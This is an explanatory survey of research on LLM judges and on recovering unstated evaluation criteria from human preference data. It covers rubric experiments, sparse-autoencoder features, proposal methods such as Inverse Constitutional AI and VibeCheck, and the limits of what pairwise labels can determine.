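In 2024, detailed rubrics seemed to make little difference to the strongest judges. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave models increasingly detailed instructions and compared their scores with people's. GPT-4-Turbo's scores correlated with people's at 0.414 when it was asked only about quality. The correlation rose to 0.468 when it was given the name of a criterion, such as fluency, and to 0.469 when it was also given definitions of the criterion and every score.

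GPT-4-Turbo may already have learned what people usually mean by fluency. Full rubrics still helped with some less standard tasks. On one collection of stories, they raised the average correlation across models from 0.273 to 0.340.

The models in that experiment are now several generations old, and later work has found larger benefits from rubrics. *RubricBench* selected pairs in which, for example, the worse answer was longer or better formatted, and good rubrics made a large difference on those pairs. Detailed instructions probably help most when they tell the judge something it would not have assumed.

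A written rubric may also have to override the standards a judge would apply without it. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, started with 10,794 choices that people had made between chatbot answers to creative and everyday requests. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote two sets of criteria, one favouring each answer. For example, one set might ask for detail and the other for brevity. A judge then received one set and had to pick the answer those criteria favoured.

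GPT-4.1 was right 95.7% of the time when the criteria favoured the answer that the original user had chosen, but 89.3% when they favoured the other one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 83.3%. Judges that relied only on the criteria should do about equally well with either set. Jia and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the average user's preferences and applied them despite the instructions.

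Another possibility is that some of the rejected answers were worse, so GPT-4o had to give strained reasons for preferring them. But a model with only 4 billion parameters, which Jia and colleagues trained on such criteria, scored 97.0% and 97.5% on the two sets, so the criteria must have contained enough information to identify the intended answer. The small model may, however, have learned GPT-4o's way of phrasing them.

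The judges had more trouble with mixed criteria. When Jia and colleagues replaced some of the criteria for the rejected answer with criteria that favoured its rival, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 72.1%. Most of the criteria still favoured the intended answer. But choosing the answer this way assumes that all the criteria count equally, and GPT-4.1 may have weighted them differently. Some of its apparent errors may therefore come from the rubric's lack of weights rather than a failure to follow instructions.

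Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, report a worse failure. They used a language model to reverse the meaning of criteria that doctors had written for medical conversations. The judge's verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. When they kept the criterion but replaced an answer that met it with one that violated it, the verdict changed in 37.7% of cases.

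The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the best current judges. Even a perfect judge would not always change its verdict. For example, an answer that never mentions a dose fails both "recommends a specific dose" and "advises against a specific dose".

Stronger judges also make mistakes on single criteria. *RubricEval* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 performed poorly on the harder items in its test of instruction following, but that explicit reasoning improved accuracy.

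### Information that the verdict leaves out

A judge that gives the wrong verdict may still contain the information needed for the right one. The TASTE results suggest this, since the models' novelty ratings predicted researchers' preferences but were only weakly related to the models' own choices. If the information is there, extracting it might work better than writing a longer rubric.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict human labels from the models' activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. On LLMBar, a test in which the answer that looks better is actually worse, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels 45.6% of the time on average, while the probes matched them 84.6% of the time.

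Some of this success came from answer length, since always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. With the influence of length and eight other surface features removed, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore contained information about people's preferences that was missing from the verdicts.

But the probes needed human labels to find this information. They may have learned from the labels which features people care about, including features the judge never used to reach its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram say they have shown only that the information can be decoded, and they caution that a probe trained on one kind of data may not work on another.

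The benefit also depended on the test. The probes beat verdicts averaged over both orders by 30 points on LLMBar and 16 on RewardBench 2, where length strongly predicted the human label. On two tests where length barely predicted the label, the probes did slightly worse.

The probes did not help when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this on two collections with 80 human scores each, enough to rule out an improvement as large as the one on LLMBar but not a small one. Probes therefore seem more useful for correcting a judge misled by length or position than for supplying a criterion missing from its rubric.

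## How are unstated criteria extracted from preference data?

People's choices can reveal a criterion that nobody wrote down. If raters keep picking answers with the steps in order, an analyst with enough preference pairs may notice the pattern even though no rater mentions it. Judgement analysis can estimate weights from such choices, but only for cues that the analyst has already listed. Newer methods also search for criteria that the analyst has not listed.

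Feature methods find regular differences between the answers in each pair, then put them into words. Proposal methods have a language model read some of the pairs and suggest criteria, then keep the suggestions that predict people's choices. TRACE, which Mittal and colleagues used to compare judges with developers, is mainly a proposal method.

### Finding features

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) develops a feature method and applies it to seven preference datasets. A model first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so subtracting answer B's numbers from answer A's gives a rough description of how the two answers differ.

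Nobody can read that description directly, because the individual numbers don't correspond to qualities that a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder makes it easier to interpret. An autoencoder is a small neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild the original from the compressed version. A sparse one can use only a few of its features for each input:

difference ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z₃₂f₃₂

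Each f is a feature, a fixed list of 1,536 numbers that the network learns from the whole dataset. Each z is the strength of that feature in one pair. It is positive if answer A has more of the feature, negative if B does, and zero if the feature is inactive. Movva and colleagues used 32 features, about four of which are active in an average pair.

This limit pushes the network towards features that represent common, separate differences, such as one answer using bullet points. The jumper pair might have a large z for giving the steps in order, a smaller one for brevity, and zero for nearly everything else. The network learns these features without seeing which answer people chose.

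Movva and colleagues found that giving their autoencoder more than 32 features mostly produced duplicates and hardly improved predictions of people's choices. Autoencoders used to study the inside of language models often have tens of thousands of features.

### Naming the features and weighing them

The autoencoder represents each feature only as numbers, so a language model has to name it. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and describes the difference between the answers in a short phrase, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times, with different pairs each time. GPT-5-mini then tests each name on 300 other pairs by choosing the answer that fits it better. Movva and colleagues keep the name for which these choices correlate best with the feature's value, z, and drop the feature if even that correlation could be due to chance.

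This test is fairly easy to pass. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a name needs a correlation of only about 0.18, so it can pass while missing most of what activates the feature. Movva and colleagues treat the names as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of z values.

The last step brings in people's choices, using a separate regression for each feature:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(α + βz + γl)

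Here l is the difference in word count, and both z and l are in standard deviations. The constant α absorbs any general tendency to choose A. β is the feature's weight after adjusting for length. Without that adjustment, any feature common in long answers would get a higher weight simply because people like longer answers. In the Community Alignment dataset, direct and practical suggestions had an average weight of 0.39. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, one standard deviation more of this feature raises A's chance of winning from 50% to about 60%.

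The regression controls for length but not for the other 31 features. If answers with headings also tend to have lists, both will seem to matter even if people care about only one of them.

### Preferences that a dataset can measure

A label can show what people prefer only where the two answers differ. If both answers in every pair gave their steps in order, no number of labels would show that people care about order. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs a dataset's measurable preferences, and the features that predict the labels its expressed preferences.

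Raters for the Community Alignment and PRISM datasets received the same instruction to start conversations about values. But PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned social justice. The labels in the two datasets therefore can't reveal the same standards.

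A developer can work out which preferences a set of answers can measure without any labels, and so before paying anyone to rate the answers. If a standard doesn't show up in the results, people may not hold it, or the answers may not have tested it.

### What people turned out to prefer

These are some of the preferences Movva and colleagues found. LMArena is a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots, and HH-RLHF is an early dataset from Anthropic.

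| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect on win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | States definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
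| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |

The effect compares pairs in which answer A has more of the feature with pairs in which answer B does, at equal length. An effect of −31 means that a refusal wins about 35% of the time if nothing else favours either answer.

The two PRISM results look contradictory, but together they suggest that raters wanted the model to engage with a controversial topic without taking sides. A short rubric could easily miss this standard.

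Some preferences reversed between datasets. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5-mini mark 10,000 pairs from each for the same list of features. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena, while PRISM's raters disliked it more than any other feature on the list. Developers often mix such datasets for training, so the combined data could both reward and penalize the same kind of joke.

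Across five of the datasets, the features predicted people's choices with a mean AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same labels. On average, the features achieved two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over chance, but the share ranged from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF.

Most of the loss occurs before the autoencoder is applied. A regression on the raw embedding differences has a mean AUC of about 0.70, so roughly two-thirds of the loss comes from reducing each answer to an embedding and taking a weighted sum of its numbers. The autoencoder's compression to 32 features accounts for the rest. A better embedding might therefore recover more unstated standards than a better autoencoder would.

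### Do the features match people's reasons?

Some of Community Alignment's raters explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these explanations with the autoencoder's four most active features for each pair of answers. At least one feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. For example, one rater wrote that the list format made a cycling route easier to follow, and the matching feature was the use of a list.

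The test ignored direction, so a rater's praise for lists would have matched a feature about lists even if the estimated preference was against them. The test shows that the features concern things raters notice, but not that the estimated preferences are right. Nisbett and Wilson's work is also a reason not to assume that raters' explanations give the true causes of their choices.

A feature's name can be accurate but misdescribe the standard that raters applied. In Community Alignment, raters disliked answers that mentioned sustainability, probably because the mentions were irrelevant to their requests. People had asked for outfit ideas or help with building a website, and one answer had lectured them about renting clothes or choosing a host that runs on renewable energy. A political objection seems less likely, since 75% of the raters described themselves as being in the political centre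 or on the left. The autoencoder receives only the answers, so it can easily represent "mentions sustainability" but not "mentions something irrelevant to the request". A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it.

Community Alignment also records who rated what, which helps separate shared standards from individual tastes. Movva and colleagues let each feature's weight vary between raters. The weight for using paragraphs rather than bulleted lists varied most. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting this one weight for each person, using 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of their other choices by only about 1%.

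### Overruling a preference

Movva and colleagues also used a feature to change what a model learned. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer typically refused a sexual, violent or otherwise harmful request and the other complied, and people usually voted for the one that complied. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest feature values and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%). Its performance on the other questions did not change noticeably.

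This is good evidence that the feature identified the labels behind the unsafe behaviour. It is weaker evidence of why people voted as they did, because someone who asks for a sexually explicit story and gets a refusal may dislike refusals, want the story, or both. Avoiding sexual content still lowered an answer's chances of being preferred after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so a dislike of refusals doesn't fully explain the votes.

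The relabelling applied the researchers' own decision that this preference should not count, rather than recovering a hidden standard for safety. They used the feature to identify which labels to change. The same change to LMArena's votes moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on the site's rating scale, so a decision like this can also affect which model looks best.

### The same features in automated judges

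In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) used this method to compare human raters with LLM judges. They combined 27,734 pairs of answers from LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the answers in each pair. Each dataset has its own human raters, but the LLM judges could rate all the pairs, so a single autoencoder was enough.

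Of its 32 features, 18 got names that passed the check. One was a focus on concrete structures and measurable processes instead of flexibility and uncertainty, which made all three judges more likely to prefer an answer and people less likely to. Framing a situation as a chance for personal growth, rather than in terms of emotions and empathy, made both the judges and people less likely to prefer an answer, but the effect was at least seven points smaller for people. Researchers starting from the usual rubrics or bias lists would have had no reason to look for either difference.

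The more readable features predicted judges' choices less accurately. Wedgwood and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict each judge's choices and extracted features from its internal layers. These features reached an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for the ordinary sparse autoencoder, but at most six of the 32 got a valid name. Although the network had the advantage of seeing the prompt, much of what made the judges predictable remained unnamed.

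The method gave stranger results on legal advice from Reddit. GPT-5.1 was more favourable than Reddit's users to replies that clarified facts or explained formal procedures, and less favourable to self-help measures such as lawsuits and surveillance cameras. The difference in effect was about 16 points. But across the Reddit data, GPT-5.1 agreed with the users' votes only about 30% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Without an explanation for a rate so far below chance, it is hard to say whether the 16 points reflect different standards.

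### Asking a language model for criteria

Proposal methods start with candidate criteria written in words. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model judges outputs by a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this by looking for a list of principles that would reproduce a given set of judgements.

A language model reads one labelled pair at a time and generates principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to every pair to determine whether the principle favours the first answer, the second or neither. A principle's score is the number of pairs where it favours the answer people chose minus the number where it favours the other answer. Findeis and colleagues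 discard any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs and keep the highest-scoring of the rest.

To test whether their method could recover standards that a judge does not share, Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels on a set of human choices, so that the answer people had rejected was marked as preferred. Without any principles, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels. With principles extracted from 65 pairs, it matched 66% on new pairs. The principles made almost no difference with the original labels, since GPT-4o already agreed with most of the human choices. When the researchers extracted principles without applying them to the pairs and filtering them, the judge did no better than guessing on reversed labels.

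Reversed labels are a demanding test of whether a judge will follow an unfamiliar principle, but the principle itself is easy to discover, because a model that can propose "prefer helpful answers" can also propose the opposite. A standard with no familiar name, such as the kind of novelty that researchers looked for in TASTE, may be harder to discover.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to propose scales on which two models' answers differ, such as formal to friendly, from a few pairs of answers at a time. Two judges then decide which answer in each pair is further along each scale, seeing every pair in both orders. *VibeCheck* drops a scale if the judges' agreement (kappa) is below 0.2 or the two models hardly differ on it. GPT-4o then proposes new scales from the pairs in which the remaining scales fail to identify which model wrote which answer.

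They tried this on LMArena votes between Meta's Llama 3 70B and two stronger models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The scales identified which model wrote which answer in 80% of pairs, compared with 72% for a baseline of ten general scales written by GPT-4o. But they were no better than the baseline at predicting which answer people preferred, with both sets right only about 60% of the time. The loop rewards scales that tell models apart, and people may not care about many of those differences.

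### Writing a rubric in a loop

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, describe a method, Auto-Rubric, that turns preference pairs into a rubric for a judge:

1. Take ten preference pairs.
2. For each pair, have a language model write criteria that explain why the preferred answer is better.
3. Have the model judge the pair by those criteria. If it gets the choice wrong, revise the criteria and try again, up to ten times.
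4. Add the new criteria to the ones kept from earlier rounds.
5. Build a core set from this pool by repeatedly adding the criterion that differs most from those already chosen. Stop when additions bring almost nothing new.
6. Go back to step 1, unless two rounds in a row have added almost nothing.

The model finally arranges the core set under five headings. Step 5 measures how varied a set of criteria is by its coding rate:

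rate = ½ ln det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

E contains the embeddings of the n criteria, I is the identity matrix, det is the determinant, and ε is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. For a single criterion with an embedding of length 1, the rate is ½ ln 5, or about 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate unchanged, while adding a criterion whose embedding is at right angles to the first raises it to ½ ln 9, or about 1.10.

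This removes repetition but doesn't account for importance. A criterion that determines half of people's choices gets no more credit than an equally unusual one that determines hardly any.

On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, the loop stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria. Xie and colleagues conclude that a small set of criteria governs human preferences. But the loop may have stopped because the model couldn't generate more distinct criteria.

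Auto-Rubric's rubric raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge on RewardBench 2 from 74.4% to 80.9%, slightly above the 79.7% it reached with principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Across four benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored almost the same with either method, at 84.6% with Auto-Rubric and 84.5% with Inverse Constitutional AI. Auto-Rubric had a clearer lead with the larger Qwen3-32B, at 86.3% to 83.5%.

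None of these benchmarks tests whether the rubric captured the standards of HelpSteer3's raters, because those raters did not label them. Xie and colleagues also ran the loop on labels based on GPT-4's scores, and the resulting rubric averaged 84.4% with Qwen3-8B, almost the same as the rubric from human choices. They count this as robustness, but if human and machine labels produce equally useful rubrics, much of the improvement probably comes from general advice about judging rather than from standards that people have and models lack.

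### Keeping the labels out of sight

Step 3 is a weak check because the model knows which answer won when it writes and revises its criteria, and a language model can find a reason for almost any choice. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which applies a similar loop to images, reports that 87% of first drafts passed this check and fewer than 4% still failed after revision.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that writes criteria without seeing which answer people preferred. For each new pair, the judge lists how the answers differ, writes weighted criteria based on those differences, and compares the answers on each criterion from −2 to 2. The judge follows a general guideline on what kinds of criteria to write. Another model revises this guideline by adding, deleting and changing items, and a search keeps the versions that lead the judge to agree with people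 most often on about 2,000 labelled pairs.

The model that edits the guideline is given the agreement rate but not the pairs. This makes it harder for the guideline to fit the quirks of particular raters, which is the problem Jia and colleagues raise with writing criteria from labelled examples. But a low agreement rate shows only that the guideline is wrong or incomplete, so the model has to guess which standard is missing.

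### How many criteria are enough?

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* varied the number of candidate rubrics that the model wrote for each training pair before merging them into one. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, then predicted which of two images people had preferred:

| Candidate rubrics per pair | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| None | 67.2% |
| 1 | 69.8% |
| 5 | 70.2% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 20 | 74.4% |

Agreement was still rising at 20 drafts, so writing more drafts seems to help. The table doesn't show whether a judge should read more criteria, because it counts drafts and not the items in the final rubric. *Support Vector Rubrics* tested this by giving a judge between one and 12 criteria for each verdict. From about eight onwards, extra criteria seemed to dilute the useful ones.

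A longer rubric would not resolve every disagreement. *Support Vector Rubrics* examined 42 pairs that the judge got wrong both with its own criteria and with human-written ones. In 19, the judge had a suitable criterion but could not apply it reliably, even when it was as simple as starting the response with a verb. Another five pairs were probably mislabelled. The other 18 seemed to depend on taste, with no criterion that a judge could check. They may reflect both individual quirks and shared standards that nobody has put into words.

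In the image experiment, examples of human choices raised agreement more than extra rubrics did. Agreement rose to 85.0% when the model that wrote the rubrics also saw selected examples with the reasons for each preference. Much of this increase came from reduced position bias. The plain judge was right 84.5% of the time with the images in their original order and 49.9% with them swapped, while the judge with example-based rubrics scored 90.1% and 79.8%. The full 15-point gain therefore can't be attributed to new standards learned from the examples.

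### Turning criteria into weights

Turning a list of criteria into a model of someone's preferences requires measuring each criterion and deciding how much it counts. *From Weights to Words* (2026) measures a criterion by comparing each option with others about 30 times, in both orders, and converting the wins and losses into a score with the Bradley-Terry formula. A language model could instead score each option from 0 to 5 in a single step, but the standard for a 3 may drift from one option to the next.

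Weights chosen by a model are a poor substitute for weights fitted to people's choices. When Li and colleagues had a model write criteria for code and score each answer separately, accuracy was 47.5% with equal weights and only 49.6% with weights the model chose. Both were well below the judge's accuracy without written criteria.

Fitted weights can also mislead, because most methods add up the criteria as if an extra point for clarity were worth the same whatever else is wrong. But a maintainer may reject any patch without tests, however clear the code is. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that assuming additive weights in such cases can distort both the ranking of outputs and the apparent importance of each criterion. Its alternative assumes only that doing better on a criterion never makes an output worse overall. Even so, in real data, a large part of the variation in evaluators'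 judgements could not be explained by any function of the criterion scores. Some of that variation is noise, and some may come from criteria missing from the list.

### What each approach can miss

Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI. They took the ten strongest criteria from each method on each of five datasets and tested which ones helped to predict people's choices. With a separate regression for each method, 43 of the 50 criteria from their method were significant, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. With criteria from both methods in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21.

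The principles missed some large effects, including LMArena users' preference for formatted text and for answers to unsafe requests. They were also vaguer than the features, such as "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity". But on one safety dataset, eight principles and only four features remained significant in the joint regression. Each approach clearly found things the other missed, though the exact score should be read with some caution because Movva and colleagues were testing their own method.

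A proposal method can find only the criteria that its language model suggests. Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's results with those of an earlier project in which 200 people described how ChatGPT's answers differed from human ones. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, but it missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and that ChatGPT sticks to the literal question while people pick up hidden meanings. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that their proposer, GPT-4o, overlooked these weaknesses because it shares them. This is a serious problem in a search for standards that judges lack, because a proposer related to the judge may lack them too. Using a proposer from another company might help, but models trained on similar data probably share many blind spots.

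Feature methods can find differences that nobody thought of in advance, but only if those differences show up in the embeddings. A real citation and an invented one probably have similar embeddings. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, so their results provide little evidence about standards of correctness. With only 32 features for a whole dataset, a standard that matters in a few pairs may not get its own feature. A proposal method could find that standard in a single pair, but a rule like Findeis and colleagues' 10% minimum would discard it.

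In both approaches, a language model puts the criteria into words, so both can produce descriptions that are plausible but wrong. One principle in Inverse Constitutional AI favours the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", and it agreed with 57.1% of the LMArena votes to which it applied. Few people would say they want an answer to be too long. The voters may have wanted more detail, which the model described as a fault.

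Both approaches also don't reliably separate criteria that tend to occur together. Dunlap and colleagues point out that an answer may seem more engaging because it is more accurate, so a preference for accuracy will look like a preference for engaging answers. Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't always separate the two. The methods also don't always give the same list twice. For example, running VibeCheck again can produce different scales.

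### Checking an extracted criterion

An analyst should at least test a criterion on pairs that were not used to find it. Xie and colleagues calculate three figures for each criterion. Coverage is the share of pairs on which the criterion favours either answer, precision is the share of those pairs on which it agrees with the label, and contribution is how much the whole rubric's accuracy falls without it. Findeis and colleagues' results show why coverage and precision should be read together. In PRISM, the principle of choosing the overly long answer applied to 96.9% of pairs but agreed with the label in only 57.7% of them, while choosing the answer with a numbered list applied to 17.7% and agreed in 71.6%. Contribution is harder to interpret, because removing a genuine criterion may not change the rubric's accuracy if another criterion captures the same preference.

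A rubric that predicts preferences accurately may still contain the wrong criteria. *PReMISE* notes that generic criteria may predict preferences as well as specific ones, so it examines the criteria themselves in addition to their accuracy. Comparing model-written criteria with human-written ones, as *RubricBench* does, shows which criteria the model missed, but it could also penalise a model for correctly identifying a standard that the human writers left unstated.

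Editing the answers tests a criterion more directly, as with the order of steps in the jumper example. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) shows why the edits should go in both directions. For the question of which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, the proposed criterion was that an answer should check the options in at least two separate steps. Removing the steps from a good answer made it worse, which seemed to support the criterion, but the edit had also removed the whole justification. When the researchers split a one-step justification into two steps with the same reasoning, the answer got no better. They attributed the first result to the missing justification and rejected the criterion.

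In that example, a language model compared the edited answers, but people would have to make the comparison to show whether people hold the standard. The sustainability result would be a good candidate for such a test. Researchers could add the same sentence about renewable energy to answers about choosing a web host, then show them to people who had asked about environmental impact and people who had not. If only the second group disliked the addition, the standard would be relevance, and a rubric that penalised sustainability would be wrong.

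## What can preference data not determine?

More labels reduce the effects of carelessness and chance. But when two different sets of standards would lead to exactly the same choices, no number of labels of the same kind can show which set people hold, so an analyst has to collect different data or assume an answer.

### Criteria that never come apart

Suppose a maintainer compares patches by their tests and their clarity. Let x₁ be how much better the first patch's tests are, and x₂ how much clearer its code is. The difference between the two patches' scores is:

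difference = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Careful contributors tend to write both good tests and clear code. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every recorded pair, the difference is (w₁ + w₂)x₁, so the maintainer's choices depend only on the sum of the weights. Weights of 3 and 1 then fit the data exactly as well as weights of 1 and 3:

| Pair | x₁ | x₂ | Difference with weights 3 and 1 | Difference with weights 1 and 3 |
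|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Recorded | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Recorded | −0.25 | −0.25 | −1 | −1 |
| New | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

In the new pair, the first patch has better tests but less clear code. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the maintainer picks the first patch 88% of the time with the first set of weights and 12% with the second. A million more pairs like the recorded ones would not show which set is right. Fitting software may hide the problem, because a program that favours small weights would return weights of 2 and 2 and predict an even split on the new pair.

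In discussing measurable preferences, Movva and colleagues pointed out that labels provide no information about a feature that never varies within pairs. Here both criteria vary within pairs, but always together.

Real criteria rarely match this closely, but a near match still increases the number of pairs needed to estimate w₁ − w₂. That number is proportional to 1 / (1 − correlation), so if the two differences have a correlation of 0.95, the estimate takes about 20 times as many pairs as it would with uncorrelated criteria.

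*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) generalises this with a quantity called connectivity, which measures how well the training pairs cover the distinctions that matter in the pairs where the model will be used. For a weighted sum of criteria, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is zero when two criteria always move together. The paper's upper bound on the error of the learned scores is inversely proportional to connectivity, assuming that the true scores are of the kind being fitted.

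They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all four models on pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The two safety datasets had the lowest connectivity to the test pairs, and the models trained on them were right 74% to 75% of the time, compared with 78% and 82% for the others. Four datasets are not much evidence, and the best model had the advantage of training on UltraFeedback itself.

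### Scores without a zero or a unit

Only differences between scores for the same prompt affect the predicted choices, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, and that amount can differ from prompt to prompt. If a reward model gives one answer about the jumper a 5 and one patch a 3, the preference pairs do not establish that the answer is better of its kind than the patch, or that either is good enough to use. A developer who discards every output below a fixed score is relying on the absolute level of the scores, which the pairs do not determine.

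The size of the weights is also uncertain, because it depends on how noisy the rater is. The formula can include the noise explicitly:

P(first patch chosen) = sigmoid((w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) / s)

Here s is larger for a noisier rater. Weights of 4 and 2 with s = 2 give the same probabilities as weights of 2 and 1 with s = 1. Having the rater judge the same pairs again doesn't separate the weights from s, since it only measures those probabilities more precisely.

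This is mostly harmless for one rater, because the ratio of the weights is still 2 to 1 and the patches keep their order. It becomes a problem when an analyst compares raters. If all of one maintainer's fitted weights are half of another's, she may care half as much about everything, or her choices may be twice as noisy. If only her weight on tests is lower, noise alone cannot explain the difference.

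### Pooled labels work like votes

Hidden context is information that affects a label but is missing from the data, such as who the rater was. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less.

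Suppose 80% of the users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20%, low-income students, gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. If the low-income students gained only 2, mentioning it would lower average utility by 0.4, and the labels would be the same. So no method that has only these labels can choose the option with the higher average utility in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that learns from such comparisons, there is a population whose average utilities it ranks wrongly, even with unlimited data.

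They also prove what standard training does instead. With unlimited labels and every pair of options equally likely to appear, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another option. This can favour something that few people want very much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three equally large groups of readers and three lengths of summary:

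| Utility for | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility. But groups A and C prefer it to the short one, and groups B and C prefer it to the long one, so it wins each comparison two-thirds of the time if people always choose what they prefer. If their choices are as noisy as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, it wins only 50.3% of the time, which still puts it first given unlimited data. An analyst could conclude from these labels that people share an unstated standard favouring medium-length summaries, even though two of the three groups strongly prefer another length.

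The Borda count also depends on which options people happened to compare. In another of the paper's examples, the response with the highest average utility comes first when a third response makes up 2% of the sample, but loses its lead when that share rises to 4%, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Hidden context does not always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count and average utility rank options in the same order if the hidden differences act like the same kind of random noise for every option. Average utility is not always the better goal either, because it can let a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, standard training achieves only roughly 1/β of the best achievable average utility, or even less, while the best method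 guarantees about 2/β. Here β measures how consistently people choose the option they prefer.

The hidden context may also be the question that raters were answering. In HH-RLHF, raters labelled some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set and on both together, then gave them pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

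To detect such mixtures, they had a model predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single score, and calculated what share of the total variation in scores the outputs themselves explained. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. A low share is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't directly measure how much people differ. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that a broad class of standard estimators cannot reliably recover how much people differ from anonymous labels, so the score ranges depend partly on the model's assumptions, such as that the scores of two outputs vary independently.

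### What an even split means

If half the labels favour answer A and half favour B, everyone may be choosing at random. Or half the raters may always prefer A and the other half B. Or everyone may think the answers are equally good and pick one only because the form requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices fit all three explanations equally well. Such choices determine only the average direction of preference.

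Asking the same people twice reveals how much of the disagreement is lasting:

lasting disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between people − disagreement of people with themselves)

If two people disagree on 50% of labels, and a person who labels the same items again contradicts herself on 20%, lasting disagreement is 0.6. It would be 1 if people split into two equal camps and never changed their answers, and 0 if everyone chose at random. It would also be 0 if everyone saw a tie but had to choose, so repeated labels do not reveal ties. A "no preference" option does, but it cannot show whether the remaining disagreement is lasting, so an analyst who wants to know both needs repeated labels as well as that option.

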